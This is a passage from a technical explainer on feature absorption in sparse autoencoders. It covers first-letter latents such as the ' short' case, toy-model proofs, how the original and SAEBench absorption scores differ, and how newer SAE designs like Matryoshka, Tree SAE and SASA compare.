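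A rise in F1 also doesn't show how good the final classifier is. An increase from 0.10 to 0.15 would pass the 0.03 threshold, although neither probe detects the letter well. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses the 0.03 test for a new SAE design, but also requires an F1 above 0.4 before a latent counts as representing a first letter.

### Exceptions without a pattern

The miss on " short" is different because nobody would guess from latent 6510's most active examples that it excludes this word, and the other S words in the same prompt don't suggest a rule. The excluded words have little in common except that the SAE has a more specific latent active on each of them. This is feature absorption, in which the more specific latent supplies the letter direction in place of latent 6510.

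In both splitting and absorption, latents that are active on different tokens share a letter. But a latent for "short" covers only a few spellings of one word. In GPT-J's vocabulary, four tokens would be about 0.1 per cent of those that begin with S, far too few to raise F1 by 0.03. An absorbing latent also mostly represents something other than the letter.

Splitting and absorption affect how latents can be labeled. The label "starts with a lower-case L" can be accurate after a split, but an accurate label after absorption would have to include exceptions, as in "starts with S, except in these words".

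### Absorption with four features

To test whether sparsity causes absorption, a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, uses artificial data with four features. Each feature is a unit vector in 50 dimensions, at right angles to the other three. Feature 0 is present in 25 per cent of the inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 are each present in 5 per cent. Each input is the sum of the features present in it. The SAE has four latents, so each feature could have its own.

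When the features occurred independently, the encoder of the trained SAE detected each feature separately, and the SAE's decoder directions matched the true feature directions.

In the second experiment, feature 1 was still present in 5 per cent of inputs, but it occurred only together with feature 0. Nothing else changed. Feature 0 then corresponds to "starts with S" and feature 1 to "short", since every token for "short" begins with S but most S tokens are other words. The general feature in such a pair is called the parent, and the specific one is called the child.

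After this change, the trained SAE no longer had one latent per feature. The post lists these latent values:

| Features in the input | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.42 |

The parent feature's latent did not activate whenever the child feature was present, even though the parent feature was present too. The child latent's decoder direction combined both features, so that latent could reconstruct both on its own. The SAE still represented features 2 and 3 correctly.

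The parent latent's decoder direction was still correct, but its encoder had gained a negative component along feature 1, which cancelled the positive component when both features were present. The child latent's encoder still detected feature 1, but its decoder had gained feature 0. Something similar would explain why latent 6510 can be at zero on " short" even though the activation contains the S direction. Its encoder would subtract whatever is specific to "short".

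Because the experiment changed only how the features occurred together, it is strong evidence that a hierarchy can cause absorption in an SAE trained for sparsity. It doesn't show how much absorption to expect in a language model, where the features are not orthogonal and nobody knows how many there are.

### Why absorption lowers the sparsity penalty

Chanin and colleagues also give a short proof that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Let $u$ be the parent's direction and $v$ the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. The proof considers SAEs with an absorption level $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

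| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| Child's | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent represents one feature. At $\delta = 1$ the parent's encoder fully subtracts the child, and the child's decoder contains the whole parent direction.

If only the parent is present, the activation is $u$. The latent values are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $u$. If both features are present, the activation is $u + v$ and the latent values are $1 - \delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is then

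$$(1 - \delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, because the child's latent adds exactly as much of the parent direction as the parent's latent leaves out. Only the sparsity penalty changes. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The average sum of the two latent values is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

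This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. In the toy model, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises, to $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption. SAE training usually prevents this by keeping the length fixed. If the child's decoder direction must have length 1, its latent value has to rise to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to compensate, and the average sum becomes

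$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

| Absorption level $\delta$ | Decoder length free | Decoder length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

With the length fixed, full absorption lowers the sum by about 0.029 instead of 0.05, but the sum still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. The fixed length also explains the value of 1.42 in the toy experiment, which is close to $\sqrt{2}$.

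The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal, always have magnitude 1, and form a strict hierarchy, and that the other latents represent everything else perfectly. Most importantly, it compares only the SAEs in this one family. An SAE outside the family could have a lower loss, and the proof doesn't show that training moves from one member to another. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the conclusion holds if the SAE learns these forms or is constrained to them. The toy experiment partly addresses this limitation, because training did reach a solution of this kind from a random start.

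A later paper, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), constructs an absorbing solution in another way. It shrinks the parent latent's encoder until the child that activates it least falls below the activation threshold, then adds a separate latent for that child. This too proves that such a solution can exist, but not that training finds it. If trained SAEs behaved like the construction, the letter latent would first stop firing on the words that had activated it most weakly. An experimenter could check this by comparing SAEs of different widths.

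### Counting active latents instead of adding their values

The sum in the proof is the L1 penalty. The argument changes slightly for SAEs that penalise the number of active latents instead. In the toy model, the average number of active latents, out of the two, is 0.30 at every level below full absorption, because the parent's latent counts as active even when its value is small. The average drops to 0.25 only at full absorption ($\delta = 1$). Full absorption still has the lower penalty, but partial absorption does not reduce the penalty at all, so the gradual path in the proof would not by itself lead to full absorption.

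Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a count penalty in a related model. Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r$, where $v$ is now the shared parent direction, $r$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. Suppose $n$ children are present at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$. One latent per child reconstructs the activation perfectly for a cost of $n\lambda$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 n$. The single parent latent is cheaper when

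$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n - 1}$$

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for cases where the parent latent replaces the children. This is nearly the opposite of what happens to " short", and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues note that their definition differs from the one in the first-letter work.

Their model still helps to explain first letters. A token is normally one word, so only one child is present and $n = 1$. The formula's denominator is then zero, and no penalty is high enough to give the parent latent alone a lower loss. One latent with the combined direction $v + \alpha r$ reconstructs the input perfectly with a penalty of $\lambda$, while separate latents for $v$ and $r$ do the same with a penalty of $2\lambda$. So a word latent that includes the letter has the lowest loss of the three, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues.

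By this reasoning, a sufficiently wide SAE would not need a general S latent, since every S word could have its own. Real SAEs have a limited number of latents to cover everything in the text, so many words don't get their own. The S latent remains useful for those words, which may be why it looks like a good detector with a few odd exceptions.

### Weak activity and looser hierarchies

In real activations, the strength of a feature probably varies with the context. In another toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary while the child's stayed at 1. The trained SAE gave these values when both features were present:

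| Parent's magnitude | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the child's latent supplies part of the parent feature and the parent's latent supplies the rest. The child's latent has one fixed direction, so it always adds the two features in the same ratio. With a unit-length direction and a value of 1.27, it supplies 1.00 of the child and about 0.78 of the parent ($\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1}$). The parent's latent adds the remaining 0.22 when the parent's magnitude is 1.00, or 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the parent's magnitude is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent can't correct this because its value can't go below zero.

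A letter latent could be weakly active on a word in one context and inactive on it in another. A test that counts any value above zero would record a hit only in the first context, even though another latent supplied most of the letter direction in both. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero. This may turn some partial absorption into complete misses.

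The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict, either. In a version where the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent of the time, the result depended on the strength of the penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the latent values for two penalties, one four times as strong as the other:

| Features in the input | Weaker penalty: parent's latent | Weaker penalty: child's latent | Stronger penalty: parent's latent | Stronger penalty: child's latent |
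|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the weaker penalty, the parent's latent was still active when both features were present, but its value fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With the stronger penalty, absorption was complete, and the SAE reconstructed the child badly when it occurred alone. If the child's latent contains the two directions in equal parts, a value of 0.70 adds about half of the child and half of a parent that isn't there. Training still led to this solution because the error affected only a few inputs and the penalty was lower on the rest.

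Absorption persisted without the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of the TopK design that fixes the number of active latents per batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. The data had 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present in 40 per cent of inputs and the child in 60 per cent of those, while each of the other ten was present in 15 per cent of all inputs. The SAE again learned a parent latent that did not activate when the child was present, and a child latent that also contained the parent feature.

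Their paper's text gives the budget as an average of two active latents per input, but the figure caption gives 12. Two is more plausible, since a budget of 12 would hardly limit an SAE representing 12 features. An average input contains 2.14 features (0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15), slightly more than a budget of two can represent separately. Merging the child with the parent whenever both are present lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the budget. The experiment therefore shows that a tight budget, like a penalty, can cause absorption, but not whether absorption would occur if the budget were large enough to represent the features separately.

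### Limits of the toy model

In the four-feature experiments, the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features. A second follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, used eight latents for four independent features. The SAE learned a latent for each feature and another for features 0 and 1 together. When both of these features were present, the combined latent was active and their separate latents were not. A latent can therefore miss cases of its feature even when neither feature implies the other, if the SAE has enough latents to represent combinations.

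Using too few latents also caused problems. An SAE with a single latent, trained on a parent feature, two child features and an unrelated feature, learned a mix of the parent and both children. So making an SAE narrower is not a reliable way to get a clean letter latent.

Forcing an SAE's encoder and decoder to share weights removed absorption in the four-feature toy model, because absorption requires the two to differ. But SAEs trained with shared weights on Gemma-2-2B still showed signs of absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents* reproduces this kind of feature mixing in toy SAEs that share weights but have fewer latents than there are features, which may also be true of SAEs trained on language models.

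### How many misses are absorption

Real letter latents also miss words for reasons other than absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined first-letter tokens in 36 SAEs. They matched each letter with a main latent, roughly the most selective one that was active on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. They counted a miss as absorption only if another latent carried the letter direction in the main latent's place.

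By that definition, absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the misses overall, but for 50 to 71 per cent in TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less. At the other extreme, very sparse ReLU SAEs with no latent for the letter missed many tokens on which no letter-related latent was active, so nothing had absorbed the letter.

One of their examples also shows how loose the hierarchy can be. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone accounted for 306. Latent 2108 detects the letters "st" anywhere in a token. It is active on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of the tokens that activate it begin with S. The corresponding figure in the toy model with imperfect co-occurrence was 95 per cent.

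Latent 2108 also falls between splitting and absorption. If the main latent's recall of 77 per cent holds on the test tokens, 306 tokens are about a tenth of all tokens that begin with S. That is enough to count as a split by coverage alone, and "contains st" is easy to interpret. But because the latent is also active on many tokens that begin with other letters, adding it to a k-sparse probe might raise F1 by much less than its coverage suggests.

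Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the SAEs, and none was active only on tokens where the letter's main latent was active. They conclude that absorbing latents aren't children of the letter latent. This follows almost entirely from the definition, since an absorbing latent must be active where the main latent is inactive. Their more informative finding is that, in the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents were active did not begin with the letter. The proof's strict parent-child relationship is therefore a simplification even for spelling, where "short" and "starts with S" seemed to fit it perfectly.

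Most absorbing latents are narrower than the one for "st". They typically detect a word or word stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". In one SAE with about 65,000 latents, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and the 26 largest accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. A researcher who finds two or three exceptions to a letter latent has therefore usually missed most of the others.

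Some of the remaining misses come from how the model encodes the first letter. Indonesian forms many verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-", where the capital N stands for a sound that changes with the verb. Among the tokens for such verbs that the probe classified correctly and the main latent missed, absorption explained only 1 of 84 with "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "meN-". Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the other misses to the model's weak encoding of these first letters. A probe can identify the letter from a weak signal, but an SAE has to reduce the reconstruction error, and activating a latent for a direction that contributes so little to the activation may not reduce it enough.

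## Turning the first-letter task into a benchmark score

The " short" example shows that absorption happens in at least one SAE, but comparing two SAEs requires knowing how often it happens in each. Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate to measure this, and Karvonen and colleagues adapted it in 2025 for SAEBench, a suite of eight measures of SAE quality. The two versions can give very different numbers for the same SAE.

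### The original absorption rate

For one letter and one SAE, the calculation has these steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter, then use k-sparse probes to find the main latent and any latents that share the letter with it through splitting.
2. Collect the test words that begin with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. If there are more than 200 such words, pick 200 at random.
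4. For each word, estimate every latent's effect on the letter margin with integrated gradients.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of the letter's words that the probe classified correctly.

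Suppose the probe is right about 800 S words and the main latents don't activate on 300 of them. If 120 of 200 words sampled from those 300 pass step 5, about 180 of the 300 are probably absorbed. The absorption rate is then 180/800, or 22.5 per cent, and absorption would explain 180/300, or 60 per cent, of the misses. Publications use both percentages, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing figures.

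Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at individual cases. They describe the cosine threshold as a quick way to discard latents that obviously have nothing to do with the letter, and think almost any value between 0 and 0.05 would work equally well. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15. The threshold is weak on its own, because about one random direction in nine in Gemma-2-2B's activation space has a cosine above 0.025 with any given probe.

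The required lead of 1.0 therefore largely determines which cases count as absorption. On " short", latent 1085 led by more than 5, so this word would pass any reasonable threshold. Chanin and colleagues expected similar results for any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0. They wanted to prove that absorption exists in real SAEs, so missing a few cases mattered less than counting false ones.

The rate is therefore an underestimate, as they acknowledge. A word does not count if two latents each supply half of the S direction, because neither has a clear lead. It also does not count if the main latent is weakly active while another latent supplies most of that direction, as happened in their toy models when feature strength varied.

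A more serious limit is that the metric stops working in later layers. By around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model has moved the first-letter information away from the word's token position. No latent at that position can then lead the others by 1.0, so the absorption rate falls towards zero regardless of the SAE's quality. Chanin and colleagues believe that SAEs in later layers absorb features too, but they analysed only layers 0 to 17.

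### The SAEBench version

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues sketched a looser score that would work at any layer, and Karvonen and colleagues based SAEBench's version on it. That version measures each latent's share of the letter direction in the activation instead of its effect on the answer.

Let $p$ be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. A latent with value $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes

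$$c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

to that direction. Let $M$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions, and let $B$ be the sum of the largest positive contributions from other latents. The activation itself has the projection $a \cdot p$. A test word gets an absorption score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents supply less than the whole projection: $M < a \cdot p$.
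3. The other latents supply at least a minimum share of it: $B \geq \tau_{pa}\,(a \cdot p)$.

The word's score is then

$$\frac{B}{B + M}$$

All other words score 0. SAEBench averages the scores of the test words that the probe classified correctly and publishes 1 minus that average, so higher is better. The percentages below are all absorption scores, so lower is better.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
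| Largest k in the search for main latents | 10 |
| Rise in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 |
| Minimum share from other latents ($\tau_{pa}$) | 0 |
| Minimum cosine for an absorbing latent ($\tau_{ps}$) | −1 |
| Maximum number of absorbing latents | all latents in the SAE |

The last three defaults effectively remove their limits. No cosine can be below −1, any positive amount satisfies the third condition, and any number of latents can take part. Every latent that adds even a little of the letter direction therefore counts towards $B$, whatever else it represents.

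### One word in both versions

The first row of this table follows the real case of " short", and the other rows change how the SAE divides up the same word. The contributions are invented. The activation's projection is 8 in every row, and any part of it that doesn't come from the latents comes from the SAE's reconstruction error and constant vector.

| Case | Main latent | Specific latents | Other latents | Original version | SAEBench |
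|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " short" as observed | 0 | 6 | 1 | absorbed | 7/7 = 100% |
| Main latent weakly active | 2 | 4 | 1 | not absorbed | 5/7 = 71% |
| Two specific latents share the letter | 0 | 3 + 3 | 1 | not absorbed | 7/7 = 100% |
| Main latent does the work | 6 | 0 | 1 | not absorbed | 1/7 = 14% |

Under the original version, the first row passes because latent 6510 is inactive, latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12, and latent 1085's effect exceeds the next largest by more than 5. In the second row, the main latent is active, so the procedure skips the word. In the third, two latents have similar effects, so neither has a clear lead.

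Karvonen and colleagues changed the score because of cases like these two. When they inspected SAEs by hand, they found some in which most absorption was partial, shared between several latents, or both. This is good evidence that the original rate misses a lot of absorption.

The last row shows a drawback of the looser rule. The word scores 14 per cent even though nothing has gone wrong, because unrelated latents point slightly towards S. This background could be much larger. If 50 unrelated latents were active, each with a value of 10 and a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's activation space, the half with positive contributions would add about 4 to $B$. A main latent contributing 6 would then have an absorption score of about 40 per cent without any absorbing latent. Real decoder directions are not random, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

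The second condition also makes the score jump. If the projection is 8 and other latents contribute 1, the score is 11 per cent when the main latent contributes 7.9 but 0 when it contributes 8.1.

### What SAEBench gains and loses

SAEBench can compute the projection wherever a probe can detect the letter, so it can score every layer. The projection also takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to run again to measure effects. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the absorption test took 26 minutes for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, after 33 minutes of preparation that can be reused for other SAEs.

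In exchange, SAEBench no longer checks whether the absorbing latent affects the model's answer. In later layers, the score describes how the SAE represents an activation that the model may no longer use for this task.

Whether that is a defect depends on the score's purpose. An SAE is supposed to describe the activation, and it can misdescribe information even when that information has no further effect. Explaining an answer requires the causal check. Chanin and colleagues similarly let the purpose decide how to treat partial absorption. They would include it when estimating total absorption, but would count only cases where the main latent is silent when asking whether a latent works as a classifier.

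One could test the replacement by computing both scores for the same SAEs in layers 0 to 17. If the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order, there would be more reason to trust the projection in later layers.

### Which SAEs absorb most

Using the original rate, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was more common in wider or sparser ones, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs on the Llama model, and these showed absorption too. Choosing a different width or L0 therefore seems to reduce absorption without eliminating it.

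Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs themselves, on the same text in the same order, so they could compare designs more fairly. The set covers seven designs, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. The SAEs were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption at the usual L0 values, and standard ReLU SAEs had the most. Absorption increased with width for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which share none of this training set-up, also absorbed more as their width rose from 16,000 to a million latents. Above an L0 of about 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage on SAEBench's measures.

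Training could explain part of the effect of width. All the SAEs in the comparison trained on 500 million tokens regardless of width, so a latent in a wide SAE had fewer examples to learn from. This explanation is less likely because Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their measures had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens, but they tested this on SAEs with 16,000 latents.

A Matryoshka SAE contains several smaller SAEs, each made from the first part of the full list of latents, and training requires each to reconstruct the activation. This changes the incentive described in the previous section. Suppose the smallest SAE has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If the S latent doesn't activate on " short", the full SAE can still use its "short" latent to reconstruct the activation, but the smallest SAE can't.

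The earlier proof makes this more precise. Let $\delta$ again be the level of absorption, so that the S latent has the value $1 - \delta$ when both features are present. The small SAE then reconstructs only $(1 - \delta)u$ of the activation $u + v$, and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Compared with no absorption, the error on such an input rises by $\delta^2$ while the sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$. The total change is

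$$\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With a small penalty, training should favour almost no absorption. SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of charging a penalty, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but silencing the general latent still harms the smaller SAE.

This solution may have drawbacks. In the toy experiment from *Broken Latents*, an SAE that was too narrow for its features learned a mixture of the parent and its children. The small SAEs inside a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design, so their S latents might include parts of common S words. An absorption score could easily miss this, because a mixed latent would still be active on those words. Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0.

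Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M on the measures that need labelled concepts, including absorption. They suspect that the smaller model represents features such as spelling too weakly for these tests. SAEBench excludes the words the probe gets wrong, which helps, but a weak letter direction on the remaining words could still be hard for any SAE to capture. Karvonen and colleagues consider the absorption test inapplicable to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network for a similar reason.

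### Newer designs

Several later designs try to remove causes of absorption or related faults. Ordinary SAE latents are never negative, so a concept with two opposite sides needs two latents. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) instead keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both sides. In one example from the paper, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

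This design doesn't obviously help with letters, because "starts with S" has no opposite. Absorption would still let one latent for "short" that includes the S direction replace two. Signed latents might even produce a new kind of letter latent that is positive for S and negative for T, since no word begins with both. SAEBench's default settings would handle the T side correctly, because a negative value times a negative cosine gives a positive contribution. Under the original score, such a latent would not count as an absorber of T because its cosine is below 0.025.

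*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when the parent is. Each level, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the activation, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The paper reports that, at an L0 of 80, its SAE matches or outperforms TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on reconstruction and on the measures related to hierarchy, including absorption.

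If the "short" latent is a child of the S latent, it can't replace the S latent, because a child can't activate when its parent is inactive. But each latent in a tree has only one parent. "Short" is also an adjective and a word about size, so training might place its latent under a latent for one of those instead, where it could still absorb the S feature. The "st" latent from the previous section couldn't sensibly be a child of the S latent, since almost half of the tokens that activate it begin with other letters.

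*Tree SAE* also gives a reason to distrust any rule that treats a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. One latent in the study responds mainly to times, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active whenever another latent detected "Republican" or "Democrat". If an S latent were that weakly active on " short", the original absorption count would exclude the word even though the latent contributed almost nothing. SAEBench would instead give the word a high absorption score.

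*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the most detailed first-letter results for a new design. Its SAE, called SASA, switches latents on and off in groups, so one group can represent a feature that needs several dimensions. The main comparison uses layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active on each token. The ordinary SAEs have the same total number of latents (24,576), L0 (120) and number of training tokens (300 million).

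The paper reports two scores. Mean absorption is the average share of the letter that latents other than the main ones supply. Full absorption counts the cases where all the main latents are below an activation threshold and another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter. In GPT-2, full absorption was 8.7 per cent for SASA and 21.4 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE, the best of the ordinary designs. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. The gap of 12.7 points is about ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

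BatchTopK's second place is surprising because the comparison also included a Matryoshka SAE, a design that had clearly less absorption on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-2 Small is about the same size as Pythia-160M, where SAEBench's results also changed, so the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on this task may depend on the model.

For Mistral-7B, SASA had a mean absorption of 25.9 per cent and a full absorption of 4.4 per cent, compared with 66.1 and 17.0 per cent for a ReLU SAE. This comparison is weaker because the paper took the ReLU SAE from earlier work, and SAEBench had already found that design to absorb the most. The scores also depend heavily on how absorption is defined. The same ReLU SAE could accurately be described as absorbing two thirds of the letter information or as failing completely on one word in six.

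SASA's grouping may improve its first-letter results for reasons unrelated to feature quality. The test examines single latents, but all six latents in a group switch on together, so a main latent can be active because another member of its group was needed. SASA reconstructs activations less accurately than the TopK SAE, scoring 98.7 per cent against 99.6 on a scale where 100 per cent means that the model predicts text as well as with its original activations. Its groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words, with an automated interpretability score of 83.2 per cent against 86.3 to 88.4 for the ordinary designs.

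The first-letter scores are for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen2, Mistral-7B and GPT-2, which were all released in 2024 or earlier and have at most nine billion parameters. The scores are weak evidence about SAEs trained on today's much larger models.

### Better scores without better features

Both scores look only at words that begin with the letter, so neither penalises a letter latent for being active on other words. This gives denser SAEs an advantage. In the original version, the absorption rate can never exceed the share of words on which the main latents are silent. Two invented latents from the previous section show what follows, assuming the probe is right about every word:

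| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 95% | 40% | 0.56 | 60% |
| Too broad | 40% | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |

The two are about equally good as detectors, but the broad one can't have a high absorption rate. A latent active on every token in the vocabulary would have a rate of zero. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 tend to be broad, so more false alarms probably account for some of the fall in absorption as L0 rises.

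In SAEBench, a denser SAE can score higher on absorption because it has more unrelated latents to add to $B$, or lower because its main latent is active on more of the letter's words. Absorption fell as L0 rose, so the second effect appears to be stronger.

It is sensible to publish each letter latent's precision next to its absorption score and to compare only SAEs with similar L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several versions of any new design with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside comparable versions of older designs. A new design that beats the others at one L0 may only be at a different point on the same tradeoff curve.

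The two scores also differ for very poor SAEs. If an SAE had learned nothing about letters, no latent would have a dominant effect on the answer, so the original absorption rate would be close to zero, which is the best possible score. SAEBench would probably give the same SAE a high absorption score, because the latent it selects as the main one would supply hardly any of the letter direction and many others would each supply a little. A low original rate is therefore a good sign only if the SAE also has a reasonably accurate latent for the letter.

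### Dependence on the probe

The probe determines which words count toward the score and, in SAEBench, what counts as the letter, so a different probe could change the score even if the SAE and the model stayed the same.

A slightly different probe direction would probably change the score only modestly. Rotating the S probe by a little over 2 degrees could lower latent 1085's cosine from 0.12 to 0.08, removing a third of its contribution. The same rotation would change a main latent's cosine of 0.60 by about 0.03 at most. In the weakly active case from the earlier table, the word's score would fall from 71 to about 66 per cent.

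A probe that partly relies on near-copies of the test words would be a bigger problem, because its S direction may contain part of the meaning of "short". Latent 1085 would then appear to carry the letter because it carries the word. The original version guards against this by measuring the effect on the letter margin, but SAEBench has no such safeguard. Training several probes on different splits, with related words kept on the same side of each split, would show how much a score depends on the probe.

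### The 2026 audit

Chanin left absorption out of his May 2026 audit of SAEBench's measures, arguing that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. He is well placed to judge, since he was first author on the absorption paper and one of the two people who implemented the test for SAEBench, and the examples above support his view.

The audit still affects how much the comparison between SAEs relies on the absorption score. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on five of SAEBench's measures, but two of those five failed the audit, partly because their scores could fall as training continued. One, spurious correlation removal (SCR), tests whether ablating a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender. The other, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether ablating the latents for one class leaves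 the probes for other classes unharmed.

Chanin also tested SCR on artificial activations, where he could construct a perfect SAE from the known features. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. The argument for Matryoshka SAEs now depends more on absorption and on the measures that did better in the audit.

The most reliable measure was sae-probes, which trains small probes on an SAE's latents for 113 datasets. When Chanin repeated it on one SAE with new random seeds, the scores varied so little that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be meaningful. For TPP at one common setting, the difference would have to be 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Even sae-probes did not separate close variants of the same design well. On several other measures, a different one of four Matryoshka variants ranked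 first in each of three training runs.

Researchers could easily check absorption in similar ways, by repeating the test on the same SAE with new word splits and new random samples, and then following the score through training. Karvonen and colleagues consider the differences in absorption between designs large and clear, with Matryoshka-type SAEs ahead by 30 to 40 per cent, so broad comparisons would probably hold. Claims that a small design change lowers absorption by a point or two need more support. The artificial data would also help, because its features include known hierarchies.

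### Whether absorption matters beyond spelling

Spelling is an unusual skill for a language model, so some researchers may reasonably doubt that a high absorption score is a good guide to how useful an SAE is for finding concepts such as deception.

Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption should extend beyond letters because its cause does. Their toy models contain no letters, yet absorption appeared when one feature implied another. Karvonen and colleagues give everyday pairs with the same structure, such as pig and mammal, or India and Asia. The argument is plausible but shows only that the incentive for absorption exists for these concepts. The other cases that Chanin and colleagues mentioned when discussing their paper, such as the "assistance" latent, also involved first letters.

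*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows more directly that absorption, as this score defines it, is not limited to spelling. It extends the absorption test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, using words as they occur in ordinary text. For example, a latent for "Tuesday" could absorb the general feature "weekday". In GPT-2, mean absorption was 46.4 per cent for the best ordinary SAE and 23.9 per cent for SASA.

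It may do less harm in these families. A person who sees a latent labelled "Tuesday" will assume it relates to weekdays, but nobody would guess from the label "short" that a latent carries the letter S. The families are also small. An SAE has room for a separate latent for each of the seven weekdays, which leaves little need for a general one, but it doesn't have room for one for every S word.

Weekdays and months seem to need more than one dimension. In Mistral-7B's activations, the months form a ring in calendar order. An SAE that splits such a ring among several latents may score badly even if none of them has replaced a general "month" latent the way latent 1085 replaced the S latent.

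SASA's results suggest that the first-letter and family tests partly measure different things. Reducing its groups from six latents to two raised mean first-letter absorption only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent, but raised family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Some of the benefit of wider groups on the family test may come from the scoring, because the test treats a whole group as one unit, and six directions can cover more of any concept than one. SASA still did better at identifying the particular member of a family when the ordinary SAEs were allowed up to six latents, with 86.2 per cent accuracy against 68.9. Giving the ordinary SAEs six main latents in the absorption test as well would show how much of the remaining gap comes from SASA's design.

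## Letter tasks in which the mechanism is known or has been traced

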